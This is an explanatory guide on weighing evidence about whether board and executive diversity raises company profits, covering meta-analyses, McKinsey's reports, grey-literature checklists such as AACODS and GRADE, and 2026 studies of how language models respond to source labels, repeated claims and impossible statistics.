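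Norway is one small country, so evidence from elsewhere helps. *The effects of board gender quotas* (De Acutis, Weber and Wurm, 2024) collected 496 estimates from 51 studies of quotas in 11 countries. Overall, 34% of the estimates were significantly positive, 21% significantly negative, and the rest not significant. For company performance, close to 40% were significantly positive. For stock market reactions, 43% were significantly negative and 16% significantly positive.

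A defender or critic of quotas could accurately quote either of the last two results, but both have limits. "Company performance" here includes environmental and social scores as well as profit. The stock market result comes from only about eight of the 87 groups of estimates. De Acutis and colleagues also recorded only the direction and significance of each estimate, so their figures don't show how large the effects were.

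They also found that papers reporting negative effects attract more citations. A model is therefore likely to encounter those papers more often, but that doesn't make them more reliable.

*Board gender diversity and firm performance revisited* (Wu, 2025) used an instrumental variable to study boards in 40 countries from 2009 to 2018 and found that women directors reduced company performance. The effect was weaker in countries with less corruption and stronger rule of law. This conflicts with the small positive averages in the meta-analyses, but those averages describe whether companies with more women directors tend to do better, while Wu tried to estimate whether the women directors cause the difference. The Norwegian dispute shows how much such an estimate depends on the instrument, so one paper of this kind shouldn't outweigh the rest. Wu's result is still a good reason not to write that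 all the research points to a benefit.

### The Nasdaq rule

Regulators and courts also deal with this evidence, and people sometimes mistake their decisions for findings about it. In August 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved rules requiring companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange to publish figures on their directors' diversity. Most also had to have at least two diverse directors, including one woman and one person from an ethnic minority or the LGBTQ+ community, or explain why they didn't.

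Nasdaq argued in its proposal that credible research linked diverse boards with better performance, while acknowledging some conflicting studies. The SEC called the research on the effects of board diversity generally inconclusive, and approved the rules mainly because investors wanted the information.

On 11 December 2024, in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC*, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's board diversity rules by nine votes to eight. The majority held that the SEC had exceeded its authority because the rules were not related to the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The ruling did not depend on whether diverse boards perform better.

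A model that writes "a court rejected the evidence for board diversity" misstates the reason for the court's decision. It would be equally wrong to cite the 2021 approval as official confirmation that diverse boards are more profitable.

### Companies that kept their diversity policies

Coverage of a University of California, Berkeley study published in August 2026 shows how easily headlines merge different questions. CBS News reported that the study found no financial penalty for companies that kept their DEI policies. The headline of Colvin's (2026) article on the trade news site HR Dive, *Companies that roll back DEI don't perform better financially, study says*, is about companies that dropped them.

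The two headlines describe different comparisons, though they sound interchangeable. Researchers need to examine companies that kept a policy to find out whether keeping it is costly, and companies that dropped it to find out whether dropping it is profitable. "Perform better financially" is also much broader than the reactions of investors and shoppers that CBS News described.

Neither headline is about who runs the companies. A company can keep its diversity policies while all its executives are white men, so the study can't confirm or refute McKinsey's results. If a user asks whether diverse leadership raises profits, a model should leave this study out or say that it is about policies.

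### When "no reliable link" differs from "no effect"

Science Norway reported Eckbo and colleagues' research under the subheading "Companies did neither better nor worse", but the statistics don't support so strong a conclusion. In the version of the five-day test that allows for prices moving together, the companies' average return was −2.20%. This was not significant at the usual level, so its standard error must be more than about 1.1 percentage points and its 95% interval must extend below −4.4%. The test therefore can't rule out a loss of 4%, which would matter a great deal to shareholders.

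"No reliable link found" means that a result could easily be chance. To say that a link is absent or negligible, researchers need to show that any difference large enough to matter is unlikely. A model can check this in two steps:

1. Decide what size of difference would matter to the user.
2. See whether the confidence interval excludes differences of that size in both directions.

Suppose a user would care about a gap of 5 percentage points between the top and bottom quartiles. Pletzer and colleagues' interval converts to a range from about 4 points worse to 7 points better, so it rules out a 5-point harm but not a 5-point benefit. They acknowledge that 20 studies are too few to show there is no link, but they also write that women on boards are "not associated, positively or negatively," with performance. Gomoryova's corrected averages convert to about 1 or 2 points, which is good evidence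 that the average link is very small.

Results can differ widely between studies even when the average effect is very small. Pletzer and colleagues estimate that 87% of the variation between the studies they pooled reflects real differences rather than chance. Companies with more women on their boards could have higher profits in some countries or industries and lower profits in others.

The claim that appointing women has no effect on profits is also a causal claim, and a correlation close to zero doesn't prove it. If struggling companies were more likely to appoint women, their poor results could cancel out a real benefit in the average.

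### A summary that a model could defend

Asked whether diversity makes companies more profitable, a model could write:

Companies with more women on their boards have slightly higher profits on average, but the link is very weak and doesn't show that women directors are the reason. Studies of Norway's board quota have conflicting results on whether it reduced company value, and a careful reanalysis found no reliable effect. Independent researchers have found no reliable link between profits and ethnic diversity among executives at large US companies. McKinsey reports much larger differences, but it has not released the data others would need to check them.

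Each part has its own evidence:

| Part of the answer | Evidence | Why this wording |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly higher profits on average" | Post and Byron; Edacherian and colleagues | Small positive correlations with accounting performance |
| "very weak" | Pletzer and colleagues; Gomoryova | Averages close to zero |
| "disagree about whether it reduced company value" | Ahern and Dittmar; Eckbo and colleagues | Opposing conclusions about the same law |
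| "no reliable effect" | Eckbo and colleagues | Not significant, but too imprecise to rule out a loss |
| "no reliable link with profits" | Green and Hand; Bermiss and colleagues | Few significant results, about as many as chance would produce |
| "much larger differences" | McKinsey's 2023 edition | Gaps of roughly 12 to 16 points for women, by the conversion above |

If the user asked only about women on boards, the model can leave out the sentence on ethnicity. If the user asked about diversity policies, none of these studies answers the question, so it would be better to start with the Berkeley study.

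## Deciding how much the publisher should count

McKinsey's gaps are several times larger than the academic averages, and nobody outside the firm can check them. A model that reports both has to decide whether the publisher should affect how much weight it gives the numbers.

### The case for and against counting the publisher

One view is that the publisher's identity is evidence, particularly when readers can't check the data. A consultancy's readers see only the results the firm chose to print, not the comparisons it dropped or what it would have written if the results had been the opposite. A firm that sells advice on diversity has a reason to leave out disappointing results, while a statistics office that must follow a code of practice has much less freedom to do so.

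The other view is that a claim should be judged by its method alone, because a calculation is right or wrong whoever did it. Interested parties often have the best data, and almost everyone who studies diversity and profit has some stake in the answer. As You Sow campaigns for diversity, the White House defends its own orders, and academics want results that journals will publish. A model that ignored every interested source would have few sources left. If it ignored only the ones that seemed suspicious, its choices would probably reflect somebody's politics. Edmans's remark about the sex and ethnicity of McKinsey's authors shows how easily a point about authors' interests can become one about their identity.

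Readers should judge what they can check in a report by its method, and consider the publisher when judging the rest. McKinsey's method section shows that it measured companies' diversity after their profits, which would be a weakness whoever published the report. But McKinsey printed no figures for its four extra analyses and won't share its data, so readers can't check those results. How far to trust them depends on the firm's interests and record. If McKinsey published its data and code, the publisher should matter very little.

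### What sponsorship does to results

The best evidence that interests affect results comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other sponsors. The industry-sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

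The reviewers looked for weaker methods that might explain this and found none. Sponsored studies were similar to the others on random assignment, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and they were better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). A reader who checked only these points would have rated the sponsored studies at least as highly and missed the difference in results. This is a serious problem for the view that checking a study's methods is enough. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told the University of Sydney (2017) that tools for assessing bias in drug studies need to take the source of funding into account.

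The difference is still modest. If 50 of every 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would be. Some of this difference may not come from bias, since companies may pay mainly for trials of products they expect to work. A model should therefore discount sponsored research somewhat, but not ignore it.

Publication in a journal doesn't solve the problem. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Data were available to others for only five of the 409. Trials with positive results probably attract more citations, so the 92% is likely to be higher than the figure for trials in general.

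These percentages don't apply directly to consultancies. A drug trial tests a product that the sponsor sells, whereas McKinsey's results support a general case for the kind of advice it offers. The medical evidence shows that interests can affect results without any sign of it in the method section, but we can't use this evidence to estimate the size of the effect in a white paper.

### When grey literature corrects a bias

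A model can go too far in distrusting publishers if it leaves out grey literature altogether. Cochrane's *Grey literature in meta-analyses of randomized trials of health care interventions*, a 2007 review, found five studies that compared published trials with grey ones. In all five, the published trials showed larger treatment effects, although the difference was significant in only one. In the three studies that could be combined, the published effects were 9% larger on average (95% interval 3% to 16%). Averaging only journal articles would therefore make treatments look better than they are.

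A later review gives less reason to worry. Schmucker, Blümle and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles*, examined seven research projects covering 187 meta-analyses. Published data gave larger effects in two of the projects, and in the other five, adding grey or unpublished data made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that leaving out such data inflates the results of only a minority of reviews. Most of the projects didn't show whether the published and unpublished studies were otherwise comparable.

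Even so, a single grey document can matter a great deal. *Searching for studies*, a guide for people writing Campbell reviews on social policy, mentions a review of a family therapy programme in which the largest and most rigorous experiment had not appeared in a journal or a book. In research on women leaders, Gomoryova also found a lower average correlation in unpublished studies than in published ones.

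But the grey literature in these reviews differs greatly from a consultancy's white paper. In the 2007 review, 55% of it was conference abstracts and 30% was unpublished data. Much of this material stays grey because nobody thought the result exciting enough for a journal, so including it counteracts the preference for positive findings. A white paper, by contrast, usually appears because a firm thought the result was worth promoting. A model should look for unpublished working papers and theses to reduce bias, but adding more white papers could increase it. The model should also check whether a working paper later became a journal article, to avoid counting the same study twice. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* lists double counting among the risks of using grey literature.

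### Scoring McKinsey with the AACODS checklist

In 2010, Jess Tyndall of Flinders University wrote AACODS, the best-known checklist for grey literature. The name stands for authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. Users answer its questions with yes, no or a question mark. The table applies 14 questions, slightly shortened, from Oxford Health's *AACODS Checklist* (2024) to McKinsey's 2023 edition.

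| Heading | Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Is the organisation reputable? | Yes | A large, well-known consultancy |
| Authority | Is it an authority in the field? | Yes | Four reports on the subject since 2015 |
| Accuracy | Is there a stated method? | Yes | A section at the back |
| Accuracy | Does the work follow it? | ? | The method section and a chart note give different profit years |
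| Accuracy | Was there peer review? | ? | No record is public; a House task force has asked for one |
| Accuracy | Is the data collection explicit and appropriate? | No | The list of companies is secret, and the diversity data come after the profits |
| Accuracy | Is it representative of work in the field? | No | The gaps are several times the academic averages |
| Coverage | Are the limits clear? | Yes | McKinsey explains which countries it left out and disclaims causation |
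| Objectivity | Is the standpoint clear? | Yes | McKinsey openly recommends diversity policies |
| Objectivity | Is it balanced? | No | It refers to "penalties" for low diversity despite the disclaimer |
| Date | Is there a clear date? | Yes | 2023 |
| Date | Does it include key contemporary work? | No | The limitations omit Green and Hand's 2021 working paper |
| Significance | Does it add something unique? | Yes | Executive teams in 23 countries |
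| Significance | Does it have an impact? | Yes | Nasdaq and BlackRock cited earlier editions |

The report gets eight yeses, four noes and two question marks on the checklist. This total is almost useless, because the checklist has no pass mark and a clear date counts as much as appropriate data. A model should give the user the reasons for the important answers and leave out the score.

AACODS has no question about who paid for the work or whether the conclusions follow from the data. It therefore misses the main problem with a white paper that presents a correlation as a cause. Tyndall's introduction partly accounts for this by placing grey reports under expert opinion and recommending that readers appraise grey studies with the same tools as published ones. AACODS is useful for deciding whether a document is worth reading, but McKinsey's statistics need the same checks as a journal article's.

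### The software engineering guidelines

Software engineers rely heavily on blogs, talks and white papers, and some have turned a similar checklist into a score. *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (Garousi et al., 2017) sets out 20 criteria worth one point each. They include whether there is a vested interest and whether the data support the conclusions, neither of which is in AACODS. The paper suggests 10 points as a possible threshold for including a source.

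The authority of the producer accounts for four of the 20 points. Another point depends on the type of outlet, and white papers get full marks for it, as do books and government reports. One more depends on impact, which includes citations, links and shares on social media. A model should ignore that point, because a claim isn't more likely to be true just because many people repeat it.

A white paper could fail all six questions on method, have a vested interest, draw conclusions that its data don't support, and still score 12, which would be enough to include it.

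Garousi and colleagues tried the checklist on five sources about when to automate software tests. A white paper from Galmont Consulting scored 16, although it had no authoritative references and its link had stopped working. A bachelor's thesis scored 12. The consultancy got a point for being a reputable organisation, and the only explanation in the notes is that the paper named no individual author. All five sources got full marks for having no vested interest, but the researchers didn't explain how they had checked this.

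Later reviewers have adapted the scheme. *A Preliminary Search for Evidence on Government Software Engineering Practices* (2026) keeps the question about interests and gives the example of a tool comparison by people who work for a vendor. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) gave sources up to three points each for authority, evidence, objectivity, currency and purpose, and kept those with at least 10 of the 15. A recent article by a famous author with an informative purpose could pass with one point for evidence and none for objectivity. Such totals let reputation make up for missing evidence, so a model shouldn't use them to decide what to believe.

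### How GRADE treats funding and relevance

GRADE is a system that medical researchers use to rate the certainty of a body of evidence, from high to very low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains a simplified version. Randomised trials start at high certainty, and studies without random assignment start at low, because confounders may remain even after adjustment. Users then lower the rating for problems such as bias, or occasionally raise it.

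The funder isn't on the lists of things that can bias an individual study. Funding matters because it can cause publication bias, since sponsors can withhold unfavourable results. Guyatt and colleagues recommend considering a lower rating for the evidence when all the available studies are small and industry paid for most of them, even if nobody has found a missing study. One of their examples is a set of 11 industry-sponsored studies of a haemorrhoid treatment, the largest with 234 participants.

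They also describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36, 22 remained unpublished, 11 were published as if they were positive, and 3 were published as not positive. In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) therefore appeared positive, while the agency had judged 38 of 74 (51%) positive. Even a careful reader could not have learned about the 23 missing trials from the 51 published papers.

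GRADE allows a higher rating for a very strong association, since a confounder is less likely to explain it. The usual minimum is a relative risk of 2, meaning the outcome is twice as likely in one group as in the other. McKinsey's "39% more likely" is a relative risk of 1.39, well below that minimum.

Indirectness is GRADE's term for evidence that doesn't quite match the question. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, compare four elements: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. The same comparison works for a business question:

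| Element | What a user might want to know | McKinsey's 2023 result for women |
|---|---|---|
| Population | A private company with 300 staff | Large listed companies |
| Intervention | Appointing two women to the executive team | None, since the teams already existed |
| Comparison | The same company without the appointments | Companies in the bottom quartile |
| Outcome | Profit over the next five years | Above-median profit in previous years |

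A mismatch doesn't always call for a lower rating. In medicine, differences between patients seldom change the relative effect of a treatment. Results differed widely between the studies that Pletzer and colleagues pooled, so companies may be less alike than patients. Guyatt and colleagues worry most about mismatched outcomes, especially when researchers measure a stand-in for what people care about. McKinsey's result would be indirect even if a university had published it.

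### How far a positive report should move a belief

A calculation with invented numbers can show how much the publisher matters compared with the method. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that diverse executive teams raise profits. A report then finds a positive result. If the claim is true, the study had an 80% chance of finding one, and if it is false, a 5% chance. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

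(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.24 ÷ 0.275 ≈ 87%

This assumes that the publisher ran one test and would have reported the result either way. Suppose instead that it ran ten independent tests, with different profit measures or years, and printed only the best. The chance of at least one positive result if the claim is false is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the claim is true, it is 1 − 0.2¹⁰, which is almost 100%. The new belief is then:

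0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.40) ≈ 52%

So far we have assumed that a false claim could produce a positive result only by chance. Suppose instead that in half the cases where diversity has no effect on profits, reverse causation links them anyway, and that this link is as easy to detect as a real effect. The chance of a positive result from a false claim then rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 70%, and the belief falls to 38%, only eight points higher than it was before the report.

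Changing one assumption at a time shows which problem matters more:

| Situation | Chance of a positive result if true | Chance if false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, no reverse causation | 80% | 5% | 87% |
| Best of ten tests, no reverse causation | almost 100% | 40% | 52% |
| Best of ten tests, reverse causation possible | almost 100% | 70% | 38% |
| One test, reverse causation possible | 80% | 42.5% | 45% |
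| Correlation certain, reverse causation possible | 100% | 50% | 46% |

If the publisher were perfectly honest, the belief would rise from 38% to 45%. Even if a huge sample proved that the correlation was real, the belief would reach only 46%, because the correlation would still have two possible explanations. Only a better study design, such as a natural experiment, could raise it much further. A model should therefore not treat a correlational claim as causal just because its publisher is reputable.

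The exact percentages depend on the assumptions. Tests on the same companies are rarely independent, so ten might be only as likely to produce a false positive as three independent tests. With three tests and no reverse causation, the belief would be 75% instead of 52%. The calculation also leaves out confounders. Including them would lower every figure in the table, except perhaps those that already allow for reverse causation. Nobody outside McKinsey knows how many tests it ran, so 38% is not an estimate of the chance that its claim is true.

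### What would restore the weight

Some facts about a report can justify more trust, whoever published it. One is a plan registered in advance, which is the most direct way to address the problem of many tests. If the publisher named its main comparison before looking at the results, readers can treat that comparison as a single test. The plan has to be public, dated, and specific enough to show which measure and years the researchers intended to use.

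Open data let outsiders run the other tests. If eight of ten reasonable comparisons are positive, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. If the data cover several years, researchers can also check whether diversity or profit changed first, which may help test for reverse causation.

A record of publishing unwelcome results also helps, though less than a plan or open data. A firm that regularly publishes disappointing findings is less likely to have hidden one this time. McKinsey deserves some credit for reporting in 2020 that it found no significant link between profits and the ethnic diversity of boards. But that result appeared alongside a favourable one for executive teams, so publishing it did the firm little harm. A report whose main finding went against its publisher's interests would be more persuasive. Similarly, under GRADE, a result is more convincing if the likely bias would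 have pushed it the other way.

If none of this information is available, a model should say what is missing. For example, "McKinsey has not released the data" is much more informative than "McKinsey may be biased".

### Kurate and the grading of white papers

Software can already do part of this assessment for medical research. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to grade studies. The system collects each paper and related documents, such as the trial's registration and protocol (the detailed plan), compares them, and links each judgement to a passage of text. It treats information it can't link to a passage as unavailable.

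One example is SPRINT, a large trial of blood pressure treatment. Kurate matched the paper with a registration from September 2010, shortly before the trial began, and found that both listed the same main outcomes. It gave the paper an A. A user who doubts the grade can look up the passages behind it.

The grade combines eight scores, including ones for statistical power, selective reporting and whether the design supports a causal claim. The causal score has a weight of 1.35. The score for funding and conflicts of interest has a weight of 0.45 and a narrower range, so it can change the final score by less than 4% of the full scale, compared with about 17% for the causal score. This weighting is close to the view that method should decide.

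Kurate also checks for serious flaws that can rule out a paper whatever its grade. It excluded 2,287 of the 4,347 papers in the collection, including 72 of the 280 with an A. This prevents good marks elsewhere from hiding a fatal problem, as they can in a simple total.

Vowels and Cummins tested how well the system extracts information from papers it had not seen during development. It matched experts' labels on 91% of items in trial protocols and 79% in published results. For who funded the study, the match was 61% in protocols and 81% in published results. Nobody has yet tested the grades against experts' judgements, so an A from Kurate is still provisional.

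A white paper would be much harder to grade, mainly because there is usually no registered plan to compare it with. Earlier editions and announcements could partly substitute for one. For example, a grading system could flag the unexplained drop in the number of companies between As You Sow's June announcement and its July release. The system would also need access to the full report, including the notes.

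The checks for serious flaws would have to change too. Kurate's are mostly about trials, with questions on random assignment and patients who drop out. For a consultancy report, it would be more useful to check whether the supposed cause came before the effect, whether outsiders can identify the sample, and whether the summary goes beyond what the method supports. Funding should probably count for more when the data are closed than when they are open.

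In Kurate, a score of zero is neutral, and a paper with zero on every measure would get a C. The system can mark a paper down for missing information only if it has read enough of the document to be confident that the information is absent. A white paper that never explains how the firm chose its companies should lose marks for that. Experts would have to grade white papers from consultancies, campaign groups and governments by hand so that developers could check whether the system applies the same standard to all of them.

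## How current models respond to source labels, repetition and statistics

Most models have no system like Kurate to grade reports, so they weigh sources while writing the answer. Two experiments from 2026 measured how they do this. One varied a claim's source and how often the claim appeared, and the other varied the statistics attached to it.

### Which sources models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact. One table might list a woman's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The researchers used fictional people, companies and places, so the models couldn't know the answer from training. They showed every pair in both orders because many models favour a table based on its position.

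They also made up the sources, which were government agencies, local newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts. Their measure compares a model's answers with and without source labels. If P(A) is the probability that the model gives to table A's answer, then:

source preference = P(A) with labels − P(A) without labels

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. The researchers then attribute A to a government agency and B to a social media account, and the probability of A rises to 62%. The source preference is 12 points in favour of the agency. Subtracting the probability measured without sources removes any bias the model already had towards one of the answers.

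Overall, the models ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to either individuals or social media. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation. This preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just responding to large numbers.

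This ranking is a sensible default for a date of birth, but it is too crude for reports, because official statistics and the White House's chapter on DEI both come from government but deserve different levels of trust. Schuster and colleagues did not include consultancies, so their results don't show where a model would rank McKinsey.

The models had to choose one of the two answers, although neither table gave them a good reason to choose either. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%.

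Models' stated preferences between sources are a poor guide to how they behave. The researchers asked each model which of two sources was more credible and compared its answer with its behaviour in 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference went in the same direction as the behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, it was the opposite. A model may therefore rely on consultancies even if it rates them as less credible when asked.

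### How repetition changes the answer

Schuster and colleagues then set one government agency against social media accounts in three ways:

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 34 points |
| One table that lists both accounts | 6 points |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30 points |

Adding a second account made little difference on its own. Printing the table twice made a large difference, even when both copies came from the same account, and led all 13 models to prefer social media to the government agency. A prompt explaining that simple repetition should not influence the choice helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking.

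Additional training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on pairs in which one table appeared twice, to match the probabilities the original model gave without the repetition. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, in a comparison of government agencies with unsourced tables. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agencies, even though the training had used only newspapers and individuals.

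That result is promising, but it comes from one small model and very simple documents. Software could have solved the same problem by deleting the duplicate table. Repetition is much harder to recognise when journalists describe the same report in their own words.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested rewording as well as copying. They showed four models news reports containing false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. Some prompts included a note explaining that all the reports came from one story. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

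| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and note | Three rewordings | Three rewordings and note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro handled exact copies best. Its rise from 64% to 76% was not significant, and with the note it accepted none of the claims. But it accepted every claim after three differently worded reports, and still accepted more than a third when the note identified the reports as rewrites. Press coverage of a white paper mostly rewords it, as the four articles about Project NANDA's survey did, so this weakness matters more in practice than the response to exact copies.

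Software can't yet reliably group articles that draw on the same source. A program that compares text found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 rewrites by language models. Another test, which checks whether a report contains new names, recognised most of the AI rewrites but only 17% of real articles that shared a source with an earlier one.

### Brands and prestige

Real publishers have reputations, which invented ones lack. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories or papers that had the same content but were attributed to different outlets or journals. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured certain names. Telling the models to disregard the source made little difference.

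Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was given the organisation's name, but in only 53% when it was given the organisation's X handle.

Prestige also affects scores for academic work. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o mini gave identical manuscripts lower scores when they were attributed to less prestigious institutions. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found a similar penalty in simulated peer review, but it had no human reviewers for comparison, so it can't show whether models are more biased than people. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias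 in Large Language Models* (2026), an institution's prestige significantly affected models' judgements, but the origin of a person's name did not. Testing only for name bias would therefore miss the effect of prestige.

Attributing a claim to a well-known outlet doesn't always make models more likely to accept it. When Metales and colleagues attributed three identical reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News instead of to invented outlets, none of the four models accepted more false claims.

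### A thread with four disagreeing sources

Pradhan and Goley (2026), researchers at Amazon, examined how models treat the numbers in a source in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. Each model read a workplace chat thread in which four sources disagreed, then gave its own estimate.

In one thread, an investment firm wants to know what share of its customers a company keeps. In one version, an analyst estimates 75%, a senior partner 45%, a bank 48% and one of the company's customers 45%. The Source Preference Index measures how far the model follows the analyst:

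index = (model's estimate − average of the others) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

The other three average 46%. If the model answers 65%, the index is (65 − 46) ÷ (75 − 46), or about 0.66. An index of 0 means the model follows the other sources, and 1 means it adopts the analyst's figure.

The researchers varied how the analyst supported the estimate:

- a bare figure
- a sensible method, using 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, with no statistics
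- the same method with a believable 95% interval of 72% to 78%
- the same method with an impossible interval of 74.97% to 75.03%
- technical jargon that doesn't suit the question, with or without statistics

With 2,400 accounts, the interval should extend about 1.7 percentage points on either side of 75%. An interval as narrow as the impossible one would need about 8 million accounts.

Two other threads contain less obvious errors. In one, about advertising, the analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the test can't produce a p-value below 1 in 3,432, or about 0.0003. In the other, about public health, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, although errors in the two measurements should limit it to about 0.75.

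### How much impossible statistics count

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a sensible method with valid statistics raised the index by 0.445 on average compared with a bare figure. In the customer example, that would move the model's estimate about 13 percentage points towards the analyst's. Unsuitable jargon had very little effect, so not all technical language influenced the models.

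Part of the increase came from the statistics alone. The impossible ones added about 74% as much influence as the valid ones, when they should have added none.

That average hides an important difference between the threads. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate:

| Model and thread | Method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
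|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, customers | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.5, customers | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, customers | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Opus 4.5, public health | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.5, public health | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4, public health | 61% | 69% | 76% |

In the customer thread, these three models gave the analyst almost no extra credit for the impossible interval, which is close to the right response. In the public health thread, where the error was subtler, they gave the impossible correlation more credit than the valid one.

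### Noticing a flaw but trusting the source

The researchers also showed each model the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review. All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five of them found the problem with the correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 found it in only 20%. None found the impossible p-value in more than 23% of reviews, so the models were mostly unable to spot the error in the advertising thread.

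The table compares these reviews with Opus 4.5's written reasoning in the threads:

| Flaw | Identified when shown alone | Questioned in the thread | Endorsed the source after questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval too narrow | 100% | 15% | 65% |
| P-value too small | 15% | 1% | 84% |
| Correlation too high | 96% | 2% | 89% |

In one case, Opus 4.5 described the interval as "extraordinarily narrow" but still called the analyst's figure the "most methodologically rigorous" and adopted it in full.

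The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the models were asked to find problems only in the reviews. In the reviews, all six models also criticised every valid claim, so the researchers counted only answers that identified the specific flaw. Another language model classified the reasoning, and it agreed only moderately with a human on whether a model had questioned a statistic. The percentages for the threads are therefore rough, but the drop from 96% to 2% is far too large for classifier error to explain.

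### Prompts to check the statistics

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the instructions. A general request to think critically had almost no useful effect. A second prompt told the models to check that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist that named the kinds of error in the threads, such as a precision too high for the sample size. The table gives the index for valid statistics first and impossible ones second:

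| Model | No extra prompt | Check the statistics | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.28 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.19 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.26 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.70 |

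The second prompt reduced every model's trust in valid statistics. Sonnet 4.5's trust in them fell slightly more than its trust in impossible ones, so the prompt made it more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

The researchers conclude that no prompt produced selective discernment, because every model that trusted impossible statistics substantially less also trusted valid ones less. That standard is strict, since in their own figures the checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics for all six models. For GPT-5.4, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.28, while trust in valid statistics fell by only 0.04. The more serious problem with the checklist is that its author has to know in advance which errors to look for.

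### What probes found inside the models

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to see what information it contains. Pradhan and Goley trained probes on one thread and tested them on another, using Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

When the models were combining four claims, probes could tell a suitable method from unsuitable jargon, scoring 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo, but could hardly tell valid numbers from impossible ones, scoring 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read one claim alone, the scores for numbers rose to 0.87 and 0.88, so information about whether the numbers were possible was present then.

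A probe trained and tested on the customer thread alone still scored 0.995 for OLMo, so that model did represent something unusual about the narrow interval. But the probes found no general signal for "these numbers can't be right" that worked across subjects.

The researchers compared four stages in the development of OLMo 3. With later training, the model became better at telling suitable methods from jargon, but hardly improved at telling possible numbers from impossible ones.

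### Conflicts of interest and funding

In some threads, sources also disclosed a conflict of interest. According to the appendix, disclosure raised the index by only 0.018 on average, about a twenty-fifth of the effect of a method with valid statistics.

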